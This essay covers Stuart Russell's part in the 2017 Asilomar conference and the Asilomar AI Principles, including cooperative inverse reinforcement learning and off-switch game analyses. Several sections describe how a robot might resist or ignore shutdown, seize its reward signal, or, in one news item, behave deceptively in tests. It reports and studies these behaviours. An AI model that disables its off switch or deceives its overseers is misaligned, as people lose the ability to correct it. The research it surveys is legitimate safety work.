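# Stuart Russell at the 2017 Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI and His Part in the Asilomar AI Principles

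## How the conference came about and what Russell did there

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He was on the scientific organizing committee of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. FLI is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. Russell gave two talks, took part in two panels and signed the principles.

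The better known of the panels was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Most of Russell's research at the time was on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Under Principle 10 (Value Alignment), designers of highly autonomous AI should be able to assure that match. The whole text of Principle 18 (AI Arms Race), as given in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack.

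### From Puerto Rico to Berkeley

The 2017 meeting followed an earlier FLI conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. That conference brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Russell was on the eleven-member organizing committee and gave one of the four overview talks on the first morning, "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence", according to the programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organizers excluded journalists and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared outside the meeting without permission.

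Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out a research agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with comments from those who attended. (Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was FLI's president.) They split the technical work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still misbehave. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means letting people correct it once it is running.

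Value alignment falls under validity. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is sound, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will repeatedly dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

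Russell and his two co-authors doubted that people could write down ψ at all for very capable systems. They argued that a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) that captured even one body of law was far out of reach. They also expected the results to be unsatisfactory, because lawmakers write for people who already share the background values. Training a system by reward has a different weakness, which is that a sophisticated enough system may try to take control of the reward signal. One possible solution was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a system infers what someone values from how that person behaves, and for this they cited Russell's papers of 1998 and 2000. The concern behind Principle 10 was therefore in print, with Russell as first author, about a year before Asilomar. On autonomous weapons, the paper lists questions without answering them,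 such as whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban it and whether a ban would be enforceable. FLI published a separate letter on weapons later in 2015.

It is hard to tell how much of the agenda is Russell's. The acknowledgements credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, both local organizers of the Puerto Rico meeting, with major input to the first draft, and name eighteen other people who gave feedback on it.

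The same caution applies to the accompanying open letter, whose signatories endorsed research on making AI robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported over 70 signatories on 11 January 2015 and named Russell first. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later counted more than 8,000. *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of the year as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), under the paper's title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The byline begins in the same order as FLI's list of prominent signatories, so Russell's first place in it is only weak evidence that he wrote the letter.

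On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had been in Puerto Rico, announced a $10 million donation for research of the kind the signatories wanted, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. FLI used the gift, with a contribution from the funder Open Philanthropy, to run a grants competition. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Russell's share was $342,727. FLI's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* summarizes his proposal, which was to build a mathematical framework for value alignment around a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of IRL, and to work out what follows from the fact that people and machines both have limited time to think. For example, a machine that learns values from behaviour has to allow for the fact that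 a person who has failed to cure cancer may still care about curing it.

*AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists what the grant had produced by the autumn of 2016. This included a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a two-player game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's values, which only the human knows. It also included a graduate course at Berkeley with about 20 doctoral students, and 19 lectures and panel appearances in under eight months, at places including Davos, CERN and the US National Intelligence Council.

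In the meantime, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $5,555,550 over five years to set up a research centre at Berkeley under Russell's direction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates this founding grant to 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy wanted to build up AI safety as an academic field, and judged Russell "more focused on reducing potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" than any other mainstream academic of his seniority it knew of. It gave only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Value alignment was first on the list of possible research topics. By then Russell was also on FLI's science advisory board, as Conn (2016) notes in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

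He therefore came to Asilomar as an adviser to FLI and a recipient of one of its grants, not as an outside expert. Musk and Open Philanthropy, who had funded the grants programme, were also among the conference's five sponsors. None of this suggests that anyone told Russell what to say, as he had been writing about IRL since 1998.

### The 1975 precedent

Asilomar was already famous in science policy. Molecular biologists met there from 24 to 27 February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The year before, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had asked for a pause in some of this work, and the meeting had to decide whether the pause should end.

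Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, report that participants agreed to let most of the research go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. For riskier work, participants also wanted bacteria and carrier molecules that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They put off some experiments altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the containment rules a condition of funding.

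AI researchers had met at Asilomar once before, on 21 and 22 February 2009, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) considered the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell co-chaired the panel, and both later served with Russell on FLI's committees. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* does not list Russell among the participants. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had modeled itself on the 1975 meeting and had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. He wrote that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

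Unlike FLI's guests in 2017, the biologists who met in 1975 wrote rules that a laboratory could follow or break, and they had stopped some of their work before they met. FLI's guests agreed on aims but set no levels of precaution and named no experiments to defer. FLI did not call for a pause in AI training until March 2023. Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the Asilomar model in *Getting democracy wrong*, arguing that it lets the people who develop a technology define its risks and leaves the public to accept the result. They point out that a gathering in 2000, which many of the 1975 organizers attended, had already concluded that the original format no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong. The 2017 guest list supports part of their criticism, since attendance was by invitation and technology companies were heavily represented. But the guests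 came from a wider range of fields than in 1975, when nearly everyone was a scientist. The speakers on policy included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch.

### The programme and Russell's place in it

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the full timetable for the five days of meetings at Asilomar. A workshop for FLI grant holders took place on 4 and 5 January. The conference itself opened with a reception on the evening of the 5th and ran until lunch on Sunday the 8th. It covered the economy on Friday afternoon, human-level AI and superintelligence on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday morning.

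The scientific organizing committee had seven members: Russell, Horvitz, Norvig, Selman, Tegmark, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova. All seven had served on the committee for Puerto Rico. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind, who had been on it too, had dropped off, though they still came as speakers. Russell's appearances on the programme were these:

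| Date (2017) | Session | Russell's part | What FLI posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January, morning | Grant holders' talks on value learning | One of five speakers | Slides |
| 4 January, morning | Panel on future directions in value learning | Panellist, with the same four colleagues | Nothing |
| 6 January, morning | Opening keynotes on progress since Puerto Rico | Fourth of five speakers | Slides and video |
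| 7 January, afternoon | Panel on the likely outcomes of human-level AI | One of nine panellists | Video |

On the Saturday panel, Russell sat with Musk, Selman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the writer Sam Harris, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark moderated, according to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

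Conn names about 157 people in and around the group photograph, one of them only as a question mark. The list cannot be complete, because it omits Hassabis, whom the programme lists for a talk and two panels. Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 participants is surely a mistake. They may have confused participants with the people who signed the principles afterwards, who numbered more than 1,500 by the end of January according to CSER (2017).

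Many of the guests ran AI companies or their laboratories. Besides Musk and Hassabis, they included Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of Baidu. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was then at OpenAI and sat on a panel about technical research. Several of Russell's colleagues also attended. Selman, Anca Dragan and Michael Wellman were collaborators in the new Berkeley centre, Andrew Critch worked there, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author on the CIRL paper.

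### The evidence and its gaps

FLI asked participants for discretion under what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement. It posted slides and recordings only with the speaker's approval, which most gave. Recordings of what Russell said on stage on 6 and 7 January are public, but only his slides are available from the workshop. The written accounts of the meeting come mostly from FLI, which had an interest in presenting it as a success.

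The liveliest independent account is *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the month after he attended. He named few speakers because conference policy discouraged reports of who said what. He thought the meeting was a "coming-out party for AI safety research" and very good at persuading everyone present that everyone else took the subject seriously, whether or not they did. He called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the cutting edge of work on AI goals. He also described a machine that is unsure what humans value and so has no natural reason to resist being switched off, an idea he said the technical people thought feasible. This is very close to what Russell's group had been publishing. Alexander may have heard it in Russell's talk, but Dragan and Hadfield-Menell had worked on the same idea and were also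 there, so the passage is poor evidence of what Russell himself said.

Press coverage provides little information about Russell's role. Metz (2018) described the conference in the *New York Times* article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, focusing on Musk's part in the superintelligence panel without mentioning Russell.

The record has the most gaps on the principles themselves. The Future of Life Institute's account of the drafting uses "we" for both its staff and the scientific committee, so it is unclear whether Russell chose, cut or reworded anything before the guests arrived. At Asilomar the guests discussed the draft in small groups, and no minutes were published. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led his table to agreement, while other tables, by Alexander's girlfriend's account, "did everything short of come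 to blows". None of these accounts places Russell at any table.

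## What Russell argued in his two talks and on the superintelligence panel

In his keynote on 6 January, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell argued that advanced AI could be dangerous and that researchers could make it safe by building machines that are unsure what people want. His workshop talk for specialists two days earlier, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, left out most of the warning and went further into the mathematics. In both talks he credited the same five colleagues (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths), so the technical ideas are not his alone.

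### Why better AI could be dangerous

Russell's keynote started from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people, because they will take in more information and look further ahead. He saw a large upside in this, since everything people have is a product of intelligence and access to much more of it would transform civilization.

The danger lies in the objective that the decisions serve. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who uses a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, though it was not what he really wanted. Russell called this problem value misalignment and thought it went well beyond AI. Economics, statistics, operations research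 and control theory also take the objective as given and study only how to achieve it. A mistake in the objective is worse when the machine is more capable, because the machine gets further in pursuing that objective.

Russell then argued that a machine is more likely to achieve its main goal, whatever that is, if it stays in existence and acquires more resources. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine needs only a goal and enough foresight to act on this, not a fear of death. If the goal is wrong, the machine has a reason to stop people from correcting it. The argument applies to machines that plan towards goals and has little bearing on others, such as a program that only labels photographs.

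Russell then listed ten reasons people give for not paying attention, with a short reply to each. The replies are uneven, as five of them show.

Russell answered the objection "It'll never happen" with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reply to anyone who is certain that superintelligence will never happen, because it shows how quickly a leading expert can turn out to be wrong. But it isn't evidence that superintelligence will happen, since experts have also been right to dismiss many ideas.

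Others said it was too soon to worry about AI, and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the situation was more like humanity spending billions on moving to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. His analogy works well because people would need air from the day they arrived, while overpopulation is a distant side effect. He also asked when people should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit in 2066. That comparison is weaker, since astronomers would know the asteroid's date and path, and nobody knew either for AI.

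Russell answered the claim "You can't control research" by saying that people can, because "we don't genetically engineer humans". This example became weaker in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most scientists condemned the experiment, so restraint has largely held, but human gene editing has never been nearly as commercially attractive as AI.

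Another objection was that people could just switch the machine off. Russell wrote, "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". Given his argument about self-preservation, the reply is sound for a very capable machine with a fixed goal. It also raises the question of whether anyone could build a machine that foresees being switched off and still allows it, which was the subject of most of the technical part of both talks.

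### The superintelligence panel

On the afternoon after the keynote, Max Tegmark asked Russell and the other eight panellists what they thought was likely to happen if researchers built human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. He began with quick questions. When he asked whether superintelligence would happen, almost all said yes. They were much less sure that they wanted it to, and several called that question complicated.

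The panel's near-unanimity is weak evidence of what AI researchers generally believed. Bostrom and Kurzweil had written well-known books about superintelligence, and several others on the stage were not AI researchers. Andrew Ng, who had popularized the Mars comparison, was at the conference but not on the panel. Russell's own expectation is clear from the premise of his keynote.

### Three simple ideas

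After the objections, Russell's next slide read "OK, I give in! Now what?" He wanted to turn AI research as a whole towards provably beneficial systems, which was also the mission of his new centre at Berkeley. Under the heading "Three simple ideas" he wrote:

1. "The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values." It has no interests of its own, not even in surviving.
2. "The robot is initially uncertain about what those values are." This is the real break with standard practice, in which a designer gives the machine a fixed objective.
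3. "The best source of information about human values is human behavior." People cannot write their values down in full, but what they do is evidence of them.

Russell kept these almost word for word as the three principles of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), changing "robot" to "machine", "values" to "preferences", and the "best" source of information, human behaviour, to the "ultimate" source. "Preferences" is clearer because Russell wanted machines to learn what people want rather than adopt an ideal set of moral values.

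Russell used the word "provably" to describe a research plan. Researchers would define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves F arbitrarily well. They would then try to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. Russell called this the "desired theorem", so he was not claiming to have proved it. He planned to make the framework gradually more realistic, since such a proof protects people only to the extent that F resembles the world. The 2015 research agenda had already noted that a sound proof does not guarantee a safe system.

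### From watching people to working with them

IRL is one way to put the third idea into practice. It infers the reward function, a scoring of outcomes and actions, that best explains what the person did. For example, someone who makes coffee every morning presumably values coffee.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, identifies two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a solution to value alignment. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a human who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the permanent aim of getting the human what the human wants. Second, IRL assumes an expert who acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee that way never shows the robot where the spare supplies are. Some actions also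 fit more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is optimal under two goals, the robot cannot be certain from seeing it which goal the person has, even if the person never makes mistakes.

CIRL turns the problem into a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which represents the human's values, but both players know the prior probability of each value of θ. In every round, both see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by asking before it acts and the human gains by teaching, so nobody has to program these behaviors in as separate goals.

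The CIRL paper illustrates the teaching with office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this at face value would infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

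Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of values. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. The human demonstrators were simulated too, so the result applies to the model, not to how people teach. Solving the game is also slow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which Russell also co-authored, reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

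In both talks Russell applied the same thinking to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The 2015 agenda had warned that a capable program might seize control of the reward signal, a problem researchers call wireheading. Russell thought the mathematical framework was wrong, because "reward signals are not actual rewards". When a person presses a button marked "good", the press is evidence about what the person values. A robot that pressed the button itself would not produce any more of what the person values, and it would lose a source of information. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical people at Asilomar thought that treating rewards as evidence would mean rethinking reinforcement learning from the ground up.

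### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell also co-wrote, uses a simplified version of CIRL to examine when a robot gains by leaving its off switch alone. The robot moves first. It can take a planned action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows what the action is worth, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. Switching off is worth 0.

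Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields, on average, 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A faultless human would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by deferring even though it thinks the action is probably good.

Now let the human make the wrong choice at rate e. Deferring loses 6e from good actions that the human blocks and 4e from bad ones that the human allows, which leaves 6 − 10e. That is less than 2 once e is above 0.4. A more confident robot has less patience with human error:

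| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs at rate e | Deferring stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 10e | e = 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 − 10e | e = 0.1 |

In both rows, the limit equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acted alone. So in this simple case, the robot defers as long as it expects the human to make fewer mistakes than it would.

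Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For fallible humans, they found the same trade-off with a model in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. As an example of when a robot should not defer, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the role of uncertainty under several other models of a fallible human. In each, a robot with no uncertainty disables its off switch.

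In his workshop talk, Russell showed this trade-off as a chart, with the robot's uncertainty on one axis and the human's suboptimality on the other. The robot defers when its uncertainty is high and the human is reliable. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 in the table moves it towards the region where it acts alone or shuts itself down. Russell left the chart out of his keynote slides and assumed there that the human will switch off the robot only when this leads to better outcomes. Unless he added this caveat aloud, the larger keynote audience heard the theorem without its main limitation.

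Designers cannot solve this by making robots as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch result

The model allowed for human error from the start, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenged another assumption, that the robot has a correct model of what the human might value. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error. One path is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the faulty robot calculates its value as 2 + 52θ. A safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty robot is unsure about θ, as Russell wanted, but the path looks better to it than the alternative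 for either value of θ, so it ignores an order to shut down. If θ is 1, the human loses 50. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of a game in which the human can never win more than 2.

Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders fixes this example, and the human can then expect to gain 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey wanted a shutdown module that was small enough for engineers to verify, would work even if the rest of the system were full of errors, and would give the robot no incentive to remove it.

 

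The objection is serious, but it does not refute the theorem. People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, and a robot with a faulty model of human values may be the one that ignores the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of errors in the model to future work.

Russell helped to find another limit. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

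| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The person is perfectly rational and the AI has the right goal, yet under the best policy the AI sometimes acts without giving the person a chance to switch it off.

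Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the AI send a few more messages, make the AI defer less. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, but a very capable system may know far more than it could explain. Not deferring does the person no harm in this example, since the payoff goes up. It becomes dangerous when combined with Carey's problem, in which an AI has a mistaken idea of what people want and wrongly believes that it knows better.

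The game also has only one human. In the keynote Russell described people as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous", and he listed this among the reasons for working hard. At the workshop he listed extending CIRL to many humans and robots as a current topic. The CIRL paper mentions a robot that serves a group with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. The difficulty is partly moral. If an action is worth +10 to one person and −10 to another, a press of the switch reveals what the person holding it wants, but the robot still needs a rule for weighing the two, which neither talk supplied.

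### What Russell proposed in 2026

Russell still defended the framework nine years later. In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he described initial answers and a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people. By the autumn he sounded less hopeful about the systems companies were building. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributes the view in its headline to him. It appeared a week after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. Russell said of that decision, "I think it's about time". In November he spoke at a summit in India and asked who stays in control as AI agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

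He made his fullest proposals that month in an interview with ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, summarized in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He still wanted AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals, and added that when they lack information, they should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. This helps a little with the problem of many people, but does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

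He also called for a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents, which he considered necessary but difficult to build. It would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, he suggested that manufacturers build a permanent security lock into chips. In 2017 Russell had stressed that a well-designed robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The shutdown code is meant for machines without that incentive, and is much closer to the independent safeguard that Carey had asked for.

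## How the 23 principles were drafted and what Russell contributed

FLI had a draft of the principles before Russell or anyone else spoke at Asilomar. Tegmark (2017) gives the fullest account of its origins in the epilogue to *Life 3.0*, which he was writing on the flight home.

By late 2016 many organizations had published opinions on how to manage AI, including the White House, Stanford University and the IEEE, an association of technical professionals. Lucas Perry of FLI read every such document the institute had found and extracted the opinions. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, started an effort to condense them, which ended in a series of long conference calls. The FLI team grouped similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic language, and added some influential views expressed only in talks or other informal settings. In December they sent the list to the people coming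 to Asilomar, asked for improvements and new principles, and revised it heavily.

The guests then split into small groups to discuss the principles on the revised list that interested them most. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the groups improved existing principles, proposed several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed everyone on how much they supported each version of each principle. It kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported, and passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium.

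On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described the small groups as a lunch session and said he found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses debate generic platitudes". His friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and some tables reportedly came close to blows. People rarely argue that fiercely over platitudes, so they were probably debating sharper wordings that did not survive the vote.

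The 90% rule applied to each principle separately, so all 23 could have passed even if every participant had rejected two of them. Actual support was higher than the minimum, with some principles above 97%, but Tegmark doesn't give figures for all 23. The rule also favoured general wording, because a specific commitment gives more people a reason to vote no.

One of Tegmark's favourites fell just short. It advised against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness. It went through many versions, and the last one, which replaced the controversial word "consciousness" with "subjective experience", got 88%. If about 150 people voted, three more votes would have been enough to include it.

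The final text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), divides the principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5 are about research. The first makes beneficial intelligence the goal of AI research, and the third calls for constructive exchange between researchers and policymakers. Principles 6 to 18 cover ethics and values. For example, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm (Principle 7) and should control the data they generate (Principle 12). Principles 19 to 23 deal with longer-term issues, such as strict safety measures for AI that improves or copies itself (Principle 22). Tegmark thought that participants in Puerto Rico two years earlier would never have adopted this last group, as the scariest word in the 2015 open letter was "pitfalls".

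### The evidence about Russell's part

Russell sat on the scientific organizing committee, gave two talks and signed the principles. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, an article for FLI about Principle 10, Conn (2017) credits him with having "helped pioneer the idea of value alignment".

None of this shows that he wrote or changed any of the principles. Neither FLI's account of the drafting nor Tegmark's credits him with any wording, and no other known source does. If one exists, it is most likely one of Russell's own books or interviews. FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists full interviews with 15 people, including Bart Selman and Francesca Rossi, who had served on the committee with Russell, but none with Russell himself.

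Tegmark's silence is some evidence, because he credits Russell elsewhere in the same epilogue. He names Russell first among those who helped FLI distil the research priorities of 2015, and mentions an article on AI that Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, which was FLI's first project. For the principles, he names only Perry, Aguirre, himself and Meia Chita-Tegmark, another co-founder. Rossi told Conn in an interview that she would be more general "than what you've written in this principle", which also suggests that FLI wrote it rather than the committee.

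The evidence that Russell influenced the principles is stronger than the evidence that he wrote them. He had spent 2016 giving talks on value alignment, and FLI drew on talks when it compiled the list. FLI had also funded some of his research on the subject. An endnote in *Life 3.0* outlines the off-switch argument, so Tegmark knew it well.

Others besides Russell may also have had an influence. Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (2017) lists three approaches to teaching AI human values. Russell's was to have people demonstrate what they want. Owain Evans wanted to account for people often acting inconsistently, and Paul Christiano wanted to reduce how much the system relies on human feedback. Russell very probably helped make value alignment a topic that FLI could not leave out, but the wording of Principle 10 was most likely the work of FLI's team and the guests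 who commented on it.

### Principle 10 phrase by phrase

Principle 10 covers only "highly autonomous" AI systems. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told Conn he would remove "highly", since even a system with little autonomy should be aligned with human values. He wanted developers to start enforcing the principle immediately, partly because this would help with the harder problem later. Rossi would have gone further and included systems that only advise a human who makes the final decision. She wanted that person to be sure the system shared their values.

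Russell agreed with Walsh on this point. In his keynote slides, Russell (2017) wrote, "We need value alignment even for subintelligent systems in human environments", and used errors in classifying photographs as an example. He also saw strong economic incentives to solve the problem. His own version of the principle would probably have been broader, which is another reason to doubt that he wrote it.

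The principle applies to both "goals and behaviors", and Russell's approach gives more assurance about the goals. His robot has the right goal from the start, since its only objective is to realize human values, but it can still behave wrongly while it is learning what those values are.

The off-switch game shows the difference. Suppose again that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, that the robot waits for permission, and that the human judges wrongly one time in five. The human gains 4 on average and would gain nothing without the robot, so the human is better off with it, which is what Russell wanted to prove. But in 8% of cases (0.4 × 0.2) the action is bad and the human allows it, so nobody could assure the human that the robot's behaviour would always match human values.

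The most disputed word in Principle 10 is "assured". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, thought it might be too strong. He told Conn that some human values are innate, and that people may not be able to teach them to a machine through machine learning, or find them by philosophy or introspection. He preferred something like "we'll do our best". FLI could have qualified Principle 10 as it did Principle 6, which says that AI systems should be safe, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible".

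Russell's idea of a machine that stays uncertain about human values is compatible with "assured", because "assured" refers to what people know about the machine. Engineers could in principle be sure that a machine has this uncertainty.

The conflict arises if designers try to provide the assurance by writing down a fixed set of values and proving that the machine pursues them. Russell argued against this kind of fixed objective at Asilomar.

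Russell's work also shows a danger in Bengio's softer wording. In an undated set of slides that FLI posted, Russell warned that if designers leave out some human values, the machine's best policy often pushes those values to extremes. For example, a traffic system that aims only to shorten journeys might send lorries past bedrooms all night, because its objective ignores noise. A nearly aligned machine may therefore do much more harm than one would expect. Bengio was still right that nobody in 2017 knew how to give a full assurance.

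The closing phrase, "throughout their operation", fits Russell's approach best. A single check before release would not satisfy it, because a machine that keeps learning can change afterwards. In CIRL, the robot keeps learning about human values throughout the game. Anca Dragan, Russell's colleague at Berkeley, told Conn that people and AI should keep refining the goals together.

### Whose values?

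The principle also leaves open whose values count as "human values". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, raised this objection against Russell by name in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He argued that people hold many different values, some of them bad, so a machine perfectly aligned with whatever values someone specifies could do great harm. Lin thought alignment was a good start but that safety also required policy and social norms. He said Ray Kurzweil and Sam Harris had made a similar point on the superintelligence panel, that people could abuse even a perfect AI.

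Russell does not seem to have replied to Lin directly, but his slides contain part of an answer. He noted in the keynote that there is vast evidence of human behaviour and of "human attitudes towards that behavior". A machine that reads about a theft can therefore learn both that people steal and that other people condemn it. This helps to separate bad conduct from what people value on reflection, but it helps less where whole societies disagree or where most people once approved of something terrible.

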